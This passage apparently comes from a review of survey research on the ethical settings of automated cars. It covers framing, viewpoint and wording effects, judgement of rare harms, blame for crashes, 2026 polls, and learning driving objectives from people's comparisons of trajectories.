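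Asking people to answer as observers may not give a neutral view, since observers' answers varied between experiments. In Frank and colleagues' online studies, observers answered much like passengers, which the researchers suggest was because most participants often travelled by car. In Mayer and colleagues' first experiment, with mostly young participants from a German campus, observers' answers were closer to those of pedestrians, but in the fourth, with an older online panel, they were closer to those of passengers. People who aren't assigned a role in the scenario may answer from the one they usually have in their own daily travel.

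### Where the passenger sits and where the car is heading

The table shows how several other changes affected people's choices in Frank and colleagues' studies. Each figure is an odds ratio, the number by which a change multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian. For example, an odds ratio of 2 would raise a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) to a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3).

| Change | Online studies | Laboratory study |
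| --- | --- | --- |
| The car is heading for a barrier instead of the pedestrian | 0.87 (not significant) | 1.08 (not significant) |
| The car has two passengers instead of one | 1.93 | 2.24 |
| One of the passengers is a child | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.50 |
| The passenger sits in the back instead of the front | 2.23 | not tested |
| The pedestrian crosses on a red light | 0.61 | 3.63 |

Where the passenger sat had a surprisingly large effect. Among participants who took the passenger's perspective, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4% when the passenger sat in the front to 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. The car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel, so the passenger had no more control in the front than in the back. Frank and colleagues suggest that participants partly blamed whoever sat in what looked like the driver's seat.

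Participants in one study appeared more willing to spare pedestrians when the picture showed a red light, while those in another were much less willing. The researchers later noticed that people might have thought the light in the first picture was for the car, which would put the car at fault. When they added a green light for the car and two red ones for the pedestrian, participants sacrificed the person crossing illegally much more often. A survey on whether jaywalkers deserve less protection could therefore have supported either policy, depending on how the lights were drawn.

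The car's original course made no clear difference. People who prefer inaction would be expected to spare the pedestrian more often when the car is already heading for the barrier, and people who prefer action to spare the pedestrian less often. Frank and colleagues found neither pattern, although the online result does not rule out a 25% rate falling to 18% or rising to 28%.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes an earlier survey with a different result. Its participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best outcome. The paper discusses that survey in the context of risk and uncertainty, whereas Frank and colleagues' participants chose between two certain deaths. Staying in lane and braking makes more sense when the car might still stop in time, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Real cars nearly always face uncertain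 outcomes, so this default response is more likely to matter on the road than in a dilemma like Frank and colleagues'.

Knowledge of the law can also affect people's answers. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, offers evidence that the presence of law can influence how people judge a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. If a government asks the public how to write a new law, the answers may therefore partly reflect the existing one.

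### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose equal treatment. They recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, roughly matched to the population, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks.

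Half of the remaining participants had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. Their answers resembled the Moral Machine results, with 87.7% choosing to save women. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did. The forced choice had made a weak or perhaps nonexistent preference look strong.

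In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" but the third didn't. Bigman and Gray could equally have described the third as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had tried a more balanced wording, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment remained the most popular answer to most questions, but for half of them its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

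Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, also pointed out that the option "treat them equally" doesn't specify whom a car that ignores gender should hit. They therefore replaced it with one of three rules that the car could follow: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

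The table compares support for the third option under the different wordings.

| Third option | Man or woman | Child or elderly person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule that ignores personal features (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

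The samples differed, and Paulo and colleagues had only 102 participants, so the wording may not explain all of the decline. Nearly everyone rejected discrimination by gender however the researchers put the question. Most people also favoured equality on age, but when the question described exactly what an equal car would do, most preferred to save the child.

Awad and colleagues also released unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still clearly favoured young people, larger groups and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the midpoint. The slider answers conflicted most clearly with the earlier choices on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality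 on the slider.

These sliders also had a flaw, because each started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas that visitor had just answered. As with the selling prices in the casino experiment, the starting point may have kept the final answers close to the forced choices. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they counted only sliders that people had moved, but those people could still have stopped too close to the starting point.

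### Text, pictures and virtual reality

A written question gives people the facts without the experience of being in traffic. Researchers have used virtual reality to test whether this matters. In their 2019 experiments, Sütfeld and colleagues compared a realistic street, seen from the driver's seat, with words on a grey background. They also compared a virtual reality headset with an ordinary screen.

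The results were similar throughout, with participants saving children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. In the second experiment, participants saved elderly people more often in the realistic scenes than in the text. The word "elderly" may make age seem like the only thing that matters about a person, but some participants also found the elderly figures hard to tell from younger adults. The researchers conclude that the methods measure much the same thing, though for several comparisons their data were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

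Differences are larger in some of the classic dilemmas that Pucci and Gagliardi review. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In one experiment with 40 people, 70% pushed him in virtual reality, while only 20% endorsed pushing him in a survey. In another, also with 40 people, 54% pushed him and 41% endorsed it. These experiments changed both the medium and the task, since people judged the push in the survey but carried it out in virtual reality.

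*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina et al., 2019) cites an experiment in which some participants chose how to program an automated car and others drove in a simulator. Those who programmed the car were more willing than those who drove to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians. A regulator who wants to know what rule people would set should ask them to set one, even if a simulator feels more real.

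Virtual reality makes a choice vivid, but the choice remains hypothetical because nobody can be hurt. Researchers can attach real incentives to some decisions, and Paulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a random outcome with or without them. This suggests that hypothetical answers may be reliable for that preference, but researchers cannot ethically make participants choose who is actually run over.

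### Which effects are biases

If two versions of a question produce different answers, the wording or setting matters, but the difference alone doesn't show which answer is distorted. To call one of them biased, a researcher needs a standard for what the answer should have been. Researchers in this field use several standards and don't always state them.

Frank and colleagues look for a universal moral code, so they treat it as a bias when answers depend on the respondent's role or the time available. Consistency is their standard, but it doesn't settle whether the quick or the slow answers are better. They point out that a manufacturer who wants emotional, rule-following answers can get them by limiting the time, though few people would trust a survey whose sponsor had chosen the time limit to get a particular result.

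Mayer and colleagues measure what they call a "self-protective bias" mainly against the principle of saving the most lives. When one life is at stake on each side, neither choice is better under that principle. Calling self-protection a bias then assumes that people should give their own safety no more weight than a stranger's. Yet the researchers also want designers to balance the interests of passengers and pedestrians, and so treat the same preferences as legitimate claims.

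Bigman and Gray judge preferences by whether people explicitly endorse them. They ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that forces people to choose between Black and white victims. The totals might show racial prejudice, but that wouldn't mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race. Awad and colleagues judge answers by how well they predict public reactions, so a preference can matter even if people disown it in a survey.

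Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) judge answers by their content rather than by how researchers obtained them. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, they reject preferences that no reasonable ethical theory could justify, such as favouring one sex, however many people hold them. This test would exclude Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing women, whether or not forced choice produced it. The test doesn't help with wording effects on questions where reasonable theories disagree, such as the right value of R.

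Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, take almost the opposite view. They argue that because moral judgment depends heavily on context, models for cars should match the decisions people make in the same context. Quick choices in a simulated street would then be the standard, and unhurried questionnaire answers would count as distorted. Keeling (2017) objects in a commentary of the same title. One problem is that drivers are forced to decide in a second, while a car's designers have years, so the fact that drivers decide quickly is not enough to justify making cars copy those decisions.

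A practical test is whether the feature changes the car's behaviour or who bears the consequences. Leaving out the word "kill" changes neither, and neither does moving a passenger who has no control from the front seat to the back, so these effects are biases under almost any standard. A countdown doesn't change the car either, so its effect is also a distortion. Researchers could show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by.

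Leaving out an equality option is a different kind of fault. People who have to choose between killing men and killing women may answer honestly, but they are saying which they would choose if forced to. A researcher who reports the result as what they want has misread it.

The pedestrian's viewpoint doesn't fit the label so easily, because pedestrians bear a risk that passengers impose on them. Kallioinen and colleagues found that people in the pedestrian's place preferred to endanger the car's occupants instead of themselves, but showed no such preference when saving themselves meant endangering other pedestrians. Simple self-interest would have produced the same preference in both cases. The participants may have believed that people who choose to ride in a car should carry more of its risk. An expert interviewed for *All things equal* argued similarly that the car's users assume a responsibility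 that pedestrians don't.

Whether a viewpoint effect counts as a bias therefore depends on the question. If a city asks residents which setting would be fair to everybody, an answer that changes when they switch places is suspect. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes the standard behind this, John Rawls's idea that people choose fair principles when they don't know which position they will occupy. If the city asks pedestrians what they need to feel safe, their answers should reflect their viewpoint. Survey designers should make clear which question they are asking, and analysts shouldn't use answers to one as answers to the other.

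### Remedies that researchers have tried

Frank and colleagues recommend balancing the viewpoints of everyone the car's decision affects. Their laboratory study suggests what this would achieve. Participants with enough time sacrificed the pedestrians 43.1% of the time when they took the pedestrian's viewpoint and 57.9% when they took the passenger's. The average is 50.5%, close to the 49.6% for observers. Balancing stops a sample of frequent drivers from determining the result, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between viewpoints. A gap of almost 15 points remained even though every participant took each viewpoint in turn.

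Showing people both viewpoints at once may work better. Many people judge one car to be right but would rather buy another. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a suggestion that this inconsistency might disappear if people explicitly considered both viewpoints. In experiments on that idea, giving people access to both viewpoints eliminated the inconsistency.

A stronger version asks people to choose without knowing which of those affected they will be. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had reasoned this way were more likely to favour saving the larger number of people in a later dilemma. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues have since applied the method to automated cars in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2024). The method reduces the influence of self-interest, but it also leaves out what people know from being a pedestrian or a wheelchair user, so a city would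 still need to ask for that separately.

The equality option has produced the clearest improvement. With it, researchers found that the Moral Machine's preference for women was mostly a product of forced choice, and this held under all three wordings. The results on age were less decisive, because support depended on how precisely the researchers described the alternative. A survey should therefore let people choose equal treatment and tell them what the car would then do, including whom it would hit.

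Among participants given more time, the difference between viewpoints was no longer significant in Frank and colleagues' online studies, and in the laboratory it shrank from about 23 percentage points to 15. Reflection may therefore help people be less influenced by their assigned role, though the online result depends on the same exclusions that cast doubt on the effect of time. The extra time was also only a matter of seconds, and participants got no new information and didn't hear anyone else's reasons, so we can't tell from these studies how an evening of discussion would affect people's answers.

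## How well people judge rare harms and large numbers

Extra time to think helps only if people can work out an answer. At the end of their survey on confusion costs, Chan and colleagues asked participants how complicated they had found it, on a scale from 1 ("very simple") through 3 ("challenging") to 5 ("extremely complicated"). The 412 answers averaged 3.04. This may understate the difficulty, because about a fifth of the participants gave no rating, and those who struggled most may have been the most likely to stop early.

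### What made the survey hard

The researchers attribute the difficulty to cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task itself, and extraneous load from how the task is presented, for example with an awkward layout or unfamiliar units.

Some participants' comments describe intrinsic load. One wrote that "too many details go into a decision", and another "struggled to empathize with an AI". To rate how bad it is to mistake a pedestrian for a wall, a participant has to consider the car's speed, whether it would steer around a wall anyway, and who is driving behind. Participants had to make five such judgments for each photograph.

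Other complaints fit the description of extraneous load. Participants found it hard to set one slider in proportion to the rest, and one person suggested that school grades or a scale from 1 to 10 would be easier. A better layout can reduce extraneous load, but intrinsic load remains in any accurate version of the question. The huge numbers added extraneous load because they were awkward to enter on a slider, and intrinsic load because the network needed costs of that size.

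Chan and colleagues suspect that overloaded participants fell back on mental shortcuts. The researchers inferred the overload from the comments and did not measure it, and people can find a survey challenging but still answer it well. A follow-up analysis could test whether people who rated the survey 4 or 5 answered less consistently than people who rated it 1 or 2. The researchers also expect that people who know something about AI coped better. If so, a random sample of road users would probably struggle more than these volunteers did.

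### Ratios that nobody has experienced

Setting R would be hard even with a perfect questionnaire. An R of 1,000 means accepting 1,000 needless stops to avoid one missed pedestrian. A commuter whose car stops needlessly once a week would take 19 years to reach 1,000 stops and 19,000 years to reach a million. If every one of Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California included one needless stop, the fleet would reach a million in under three weeks. Respondents thinking about a commute may therefore give very different answers from those thinking about a fleet, even if they care equally about pedestrians.

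Professionals also make mistakes with such numbers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) told respondents to assume that the average driver has a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash. To clarify the question, the researchers correctly explained that a car 50% safer would lower this chance to 1 in 1,200. They also said that a car 10% safer would lower it to 1 in 660, a small error, since the correct figure is 1 in 667.

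People also can't rely on their own driving experience to predict an automated vehicle's mistakes, because the vehicle will often make different ones. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) gives the example of a drunk person who jumps in front of a car. That is difficult for a human driver but perhaps not for a machine, which reacts faster. A machine may have more trouble with a stationary vehicle that it can pass only by illegally crossing the central line.

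### When the size of a harm barely matters

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value preventing a large harm little more than preventing a small one. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and base their answer on how that makes them feel. Critics replied that respondents were also told what share of the bird population would die, which was about 2% or less in every case, so they had some reason to treat the three cases alike.

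People take some account of numbers when they judge automated cars. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, more participants approved of sacrificing a passenger as the number of pedestrians saved rose. Chan and colleagues' survey can't show whether scope insensitivity affects confusion costs, because each photograph marked only one object, so participants didn't have to compare missing one pedestrian with missing ten.

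The effect on R would depend on the scale. Suppose a respondent feels that missing a person is far worse than a needless stop, but the feeling doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. On a scale from 1 to 10, she might give the miss a 9 and the false alarm a 3. R is then 3, and the car reports a person only when the probability that one is there exceeds 25%. On Chan and colleagues' slider, where each step means ten times worse, she might set the two mistakes three steps apart. R is then 1,000, and the threshold is about 0.1%. Her feeling is the same in both cases, so the scale largely determines R.

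### When the probability barely matters

Someone who neglects probability responds to how bad an outcome would be and gives little weight to how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee showed this in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical electric shock. The median was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, which provokes less emotion, the medians were $1 and $18.

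A child's death arouses more feeling than an electric shock, so a respondent who pictures one may feel as strongly that the car should brake at a 0.01% probability as at 10%. Braking at 0.01% implies an R of at least 9,999. Chan and colleagues' survey did nothing to counteract this, because participants rated each confusion as if it had already happened, without seeing a probability. But the same person might also picture a lorry hitting the car from behind after a needless stop, and so rate a false alarm as worse too. This is how higher ratings led the network to miss more people in that survey. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a very small chance as no chance at all, in which case they would let the car drive on at 2%.

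The nearest evidence on automated cars concerns betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect. As Shariff and colleagues describe it, participants in an earlier experiment chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of being ineffective. The other had only a 1% chance of being ineffective but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, and people willingly chose the first. Their choice makes sense only if they consider harm from the vaccine at least 100 times as bad as being left unprotected, since

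0.02 = 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100.

Some people may really hold that view, but others may have responded more to the word "harm" than to the figure of 0.01%. Automatic braking is also a safety feature, and it can injure a passenger when it reacts to a shadow. Betrayal aversion could therefore lead people to rate a false alarm as worse, which would lower R, although Shariff and colleagues are mainly worried about how the public reacts to deaths.

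### Most drivers think they are better than most drivers

Many people also misjudge the human driver they compare the car with. In 1981 Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to rank their driving against that of others in their group. Among the Americans, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver, as did 77% of the Swedes, although at most half of any group can be.

Shariff and colleagues tested whether this belief makes people demand more of automated cars. In their first study, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Half of the respondents also stated how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving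 car that was 10% safer than average. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety.

Most drivers could truthfully give an answer as high as the 66% if a few drivers had most of the crashes. For example, if nine drivers have one crash each in a decade and a tenth has eleven, they have 20 crashes between them. If everyone drove like the nine, there would be ten, so nine of the ten drivers would be right to say that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, which can't be right for a representative sample.

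The third study tested whether overrating their own driving causes people to demand safer automated cars. The researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. These participants placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but the safety they demanded of automated cars did not fall significantly. An inflated view of one's own driving therefore predicts high demands on automated cars but may not cause them. Part of the correlation could arise because respondents answered both questions on similar sliders, and some people may push every slider further to the right.

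This belief affects how safe people demand the car to be overall more than it affects R. A driver who claims never to overlook anyone and never to brake without reason might judge both kinds of mistake by the car harshly. If both costs rise by the same factor, R does not change.

### Why people ask more of a machine

On average, participants in the third study wanted an automated car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the gap to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. They suggest that news coverage adds to people's fear of automated cars. Of the roughly 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2018, the one that received the most attention was that of a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car. Not everyone is averse, however. In the second study, 19 people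 would have ridden in an automated car that ranked among the very worst drivers, and only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

Delaying autonomous vehicles until they meet high safety demands can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But the estimate assumes that people would use them.

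### Who gets the blame

In two studies by Franklin and colleagues, with 198 and 317 participants, people read short stories about a driver's mistake that led to a crash. They blamed an automated car more than a human for the same mistakes, even though they thought the situations were harder for the car. Difficulty also clearly affected blame, which in the second study averaged about 73 out of 100 per story in simple situations and 47 in complex ones. In experiments in China by Liu and colleagues, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants also judged a crash more severe when automation caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. If that holds for confusion costs, people will assign a higher cost to a pedestrian missed by a machine than to one missed by a person.

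The pattern changes when a human shares control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars in which one driver steers and another is supposed to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one, human or machine. When both failed to avoid a pedestrian, they blamed the machine less than the human:

| Who was driving | Who was supposed to step in | Average blame for the car and its maker |
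| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Nobody | 76 |
| Machine | Human | 60 |
| Human | Machine | 49 |

Participants rated the machine and the human about equally competent, so perceived competence doesn't explain this. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people mainly blamed the human driver, even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to intervene. With full automation, the 396 participants in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* put little blame on the user and much of it on the manufacturer and the government.

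Studies may disagree partly because their participants know different amounts about the crash. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found that 2,647 participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the details were unspecified. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories that made clear who had broken a norm. Participants gave more blame to whoever had broken it, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. People may assume the worst of a machine mainly when they have to guess the missing details.

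All these experiments begin with a crash, so they provide no evidence on how people judge a car that brakes needlessly. A company that sets R to avoid blame would have good reason to set it high, because a pedestrian's death leads to an inquiry and a needless stop usually doesn't. A high R might suit pedestrians, but it would reflect the company's risk of being blamed rather than anyone's considered view of how the two mistakes compare.

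### What the 2026 polls measure

Polls from 2026 show widespread unease about driverless cars. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In Britain the figure was 73%, the highest of the countries covered in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. In the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), Londoners opposed robotaxis by 42% to 29%. Their most common worry, chosen by 48%, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations.

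YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans which kind of car was safer at present:

| Comparison | Human-driven car | Driverless car | No difference or not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riding with an average person at the wheel | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| Riding with yourself at the wheel | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Meeting the car at a crosswalk (average person driving) | 61% | 11% | 27% |

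Comparing the machine with the respondent instead of the average driver raised the human's lead by only six percentage points. Most people already considered the average driver safer than the machine, so an inflated view of their own driving can't be the main reason for their distrust.

Whether a driverless car is safer is a question of fact, and these respondents appear to be wrong about the largest American operator, Waymo. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cites Waymo's figures, which show that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads, over more than 220 million miles. Other companies' cars may be less safe, and the poll didn't name an operator.

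Someone's discomfort may come from a false belief about safety and reveal nothing about their values. Comfort also varies with experience. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must come from nervous people avoiding the cars, but if a few rides put people at ease, they have probably learned what the ride is like rather than changed how much they care about pedestrians. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated trains rose over those years while comfort with robotaxis fell. A general shift in how much people value safety is unlikely to explain both trends.

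People can also be uneasy for reasons that no confusion cost could address. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most. Even discomfort about the driving itself doesn't show which setting a person would want. Two people might both tick "not at all comfortable", one because the car might overlook a cyclist and the other because it might brake hard on a fast road. The first has a reason to want a higher R and the second a lower one.

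### When a higher demand is reasonable

People may have good reasons to demand more of an automated car than of a human driver. Researchers who call these demands a bias assume that equal risks deserve equal treatment.

Drunk and exhausted drivers raise the average crash rate, so a sober, careful person who switches to a self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver may face greater risk. Shariff and colleagues agree that this is true of very safe drivers. They also point out that proving a small improvement would take billions of miles of driving, and while the evidence is limited, it is sensible to ask for a safety margin.

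Control also matters, since a parent can drive more slowly with a baby in the back, but a robotaxi passenger has to accept whatever setting the company chose. Lack of control explains only part of the gap between 79% and 68%, because the people asked about human drivers were also imagining themselves as passengers. Pedestrians never control the car coming towards them, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Their complaint is that a company is exposing them to risk for profit without asking. Yet *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because human drivers also expose them to risk.

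The most distinctive reason is that a flaw in shared software can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than its remote staff could answer, and several stopped at the same dark intersections. Slotkin draws the opposite lesson from this event, noting that none of the cars crashed and nobody was hurt, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers.

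Both readings are fair, and correlated failure doesn't clearly favour a higher R. The San Francisco cars failed by being too cautious, and a hundred cars that stop at once can block an ambulance. Shared software therefore multiplies the harm from false alarms as well as from missed pedestrians. Correlated failure is still a good reason for regulators to demand more testing before a fleet expands.

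### Making the question easier

If people's demands are partly mistaken and partly reasonable, a survey should correct the mistakes without steering people's values. Shariff and colleagues tested telling participants about a bias, but this did not lower what participants asked of automated cars. The participants were not necessarily at fault, since they may have had other reasons for their answers.

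A simpler scale would address one of the complaints about Chan and colleagues' survey, but on a scale from 1 to 10, R couldn't go above 10, so the car would never report a person when the probability that one was there was below about 9%. Designers could offer words instead and translate them into numbers afterwards, but then whoever decides whether "very serious" means 100 or 10,000 sets the threshold. Shariff and colleagues came closest to testing a simpler scale. They suspected that many people had misread the measure in their first study, the share of accidents avoided, so they used a percentile in the second. The percentile was easier to understand, but people's demands remained high.

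Practice rounds look promising, judging by participants' comments. One wrote that they had got a sense of what to rate higher or lower "only in the course of the survey". Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of a training effect but did not test for one. They could do so with their existing data by checking whether participants' later ratings are more consistent than their first few. If they are, researchers could discard the early ratings in future surveys or label them as practice.

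Psychologists have tested the effect of stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "2 in 100", mostly outside driving. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reasoned much better about problems such as medical test results when they saw counts of people instead of percentages. A driving survey could replace "a 2% probability" with "of every 100 times the car sees something like this, a person is there twice". This wording also makes it easier to imagine the 98 times the car would stop needlessly. But counts can also make a danger more vivid. Slovic and colleagues found in 2000 that clinicians judged a patient more dangerous when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than when they read that the patient had a 20% chance of being violent.

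Chan and colleagues proposed displays of consequences but did not test them with their participants. Such displays would deal most directly with large ratios, because people could compare outcomes without handling the ratios. But a display can also bias the answers. If it marks every missed pedestrian with a coloured dot and reduces the false alarms to a small pie chart, people will probably choose a higher R than if it also shows the passengers thrown forward in each needless stop.

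## Whether stated preferences produce the driving people want

Someone can understand a survey question, answer it honestly, give the same answer a month later, and still get a car that drives in a way they dislike. For example, the groups in Chan and colleagues' survey that rated a missed pedestrian as worse got a network that missed more pedestrians. One response is to stop asking people to rate how bad each error is. Engineers can instead show them two ways of driving through the same scene, ask which is better, and use software to infer from many such choices what the car should aim for.

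### Learning an objective from comparisons

A trajectory is a car's path and speed over a few seconds. Software describes each trajectory by a list of features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven, including the car's speed, its distance from other cars and its position in the lane. A reward function scores the trajectory by a weighted sum of these features, much like the goal function Gros and colleagues proposed. The planner searches for the trajectory with the highest score.

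As in Noothigattu and colleagues' models of voters, the software chooses the weights that best explain people's choices. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Under the formula, an option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The formula therefore allows for people who waver when two scores are close, as participants did when choosing between evenly matched kidney patients.

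Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, and only two features count. Each metre of gap adds 3 points, and each second of delay subtracts 0.5.

- A wide pass leaves 2 metres and costs 6 seconds: 3 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 3
- A close pass leaves 1 metre and costs 2 seconds: 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2

The formula gives a 73% chance that a person with these weights will choose the wide pass.

In practice the software has to work backwards from the choices. A woman who reliably chooses the wide pass must value the extra metre at more than the four extra seconds it takes. If she would reject the wide pass when it took 12 seconds, she values the metre at less than ten seconds. Any figure between four and ten fits both answers. The planner then has to choose between three ways of passing. The table measures their scores in seconds:

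| Gap | Delay | Score if a metre is worth 6 seconds | Score if a metre is worth 8 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 2 seconds | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 metres | 4 seconds | 5 | 8 |
| 2 metres | 7.5 seconds | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The car leaves a gap of 1.5 metres at 6 seconds per metre, and 2 metres at 8. Both gaps are consistent with everything she told the engineers. More comparisons would narrow the range, but *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only how the trajectories rank and do not uniquely determine the reward at each step. Its method has people mark the reasons for each choice, and trains the software to predict those reasons as well.

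The designer's list of features also limits what people can express. The seven features in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* include distance from other cars but not from cyclists, so no answer could have given space around cyclists its own weight. The designers also generated the questions from 40 traffic scenes and 19 reward functions they considered plausible. They sensibly left out reward functions that encouraged crashing, but people could choose only between compromises the designers had thought of.

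### Why copying the owner doesn't work

Engineers could also skip the questions and have the car copy its owner's driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want that. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator, then came back later to ride as passengers through some of the same situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning at a junction. Each situation came in four driving styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one, which mostly kept larger distances and took turns more slowly. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles so participants wouldn't recognise their own drives.

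Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tests. Yet on each test, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, though between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style people preferred correlated strongly with the one they took for their own (0.86), which correlated only weakly with how they had really driven (0.40). One participant, riding through a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

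The experiment was small, and its main statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people. The difference was clear on only two of the four driving tasks. On a third, the average preference was more aggressive than the participants' own driving, because several of them had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. The simulator didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel hard braking. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), had a similar result. Its participants misidentified their own style and generally rated it below a passive one.

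Someone who asks for a car that "drives like me" may be sincere and consistent and still be unhappy with a car that copies her driving accurately. Asking her to compare drives as a passenger should work better than recording how she drives, but it would still leave out people outside the car. Basu and colleagues' participants rated each driving style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own, but nobody rated the styles as a pedestrian or as someone in the car behind.

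### Named values in a speed controller

Engineers can also start from named values and write the reward function by hand. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) did this in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* for a car approaching a crosswalk that another vehicle blocks from view. They turned values such as safety, legality and mobility into a method for controlling speed and tested it on a real car on a closed course.

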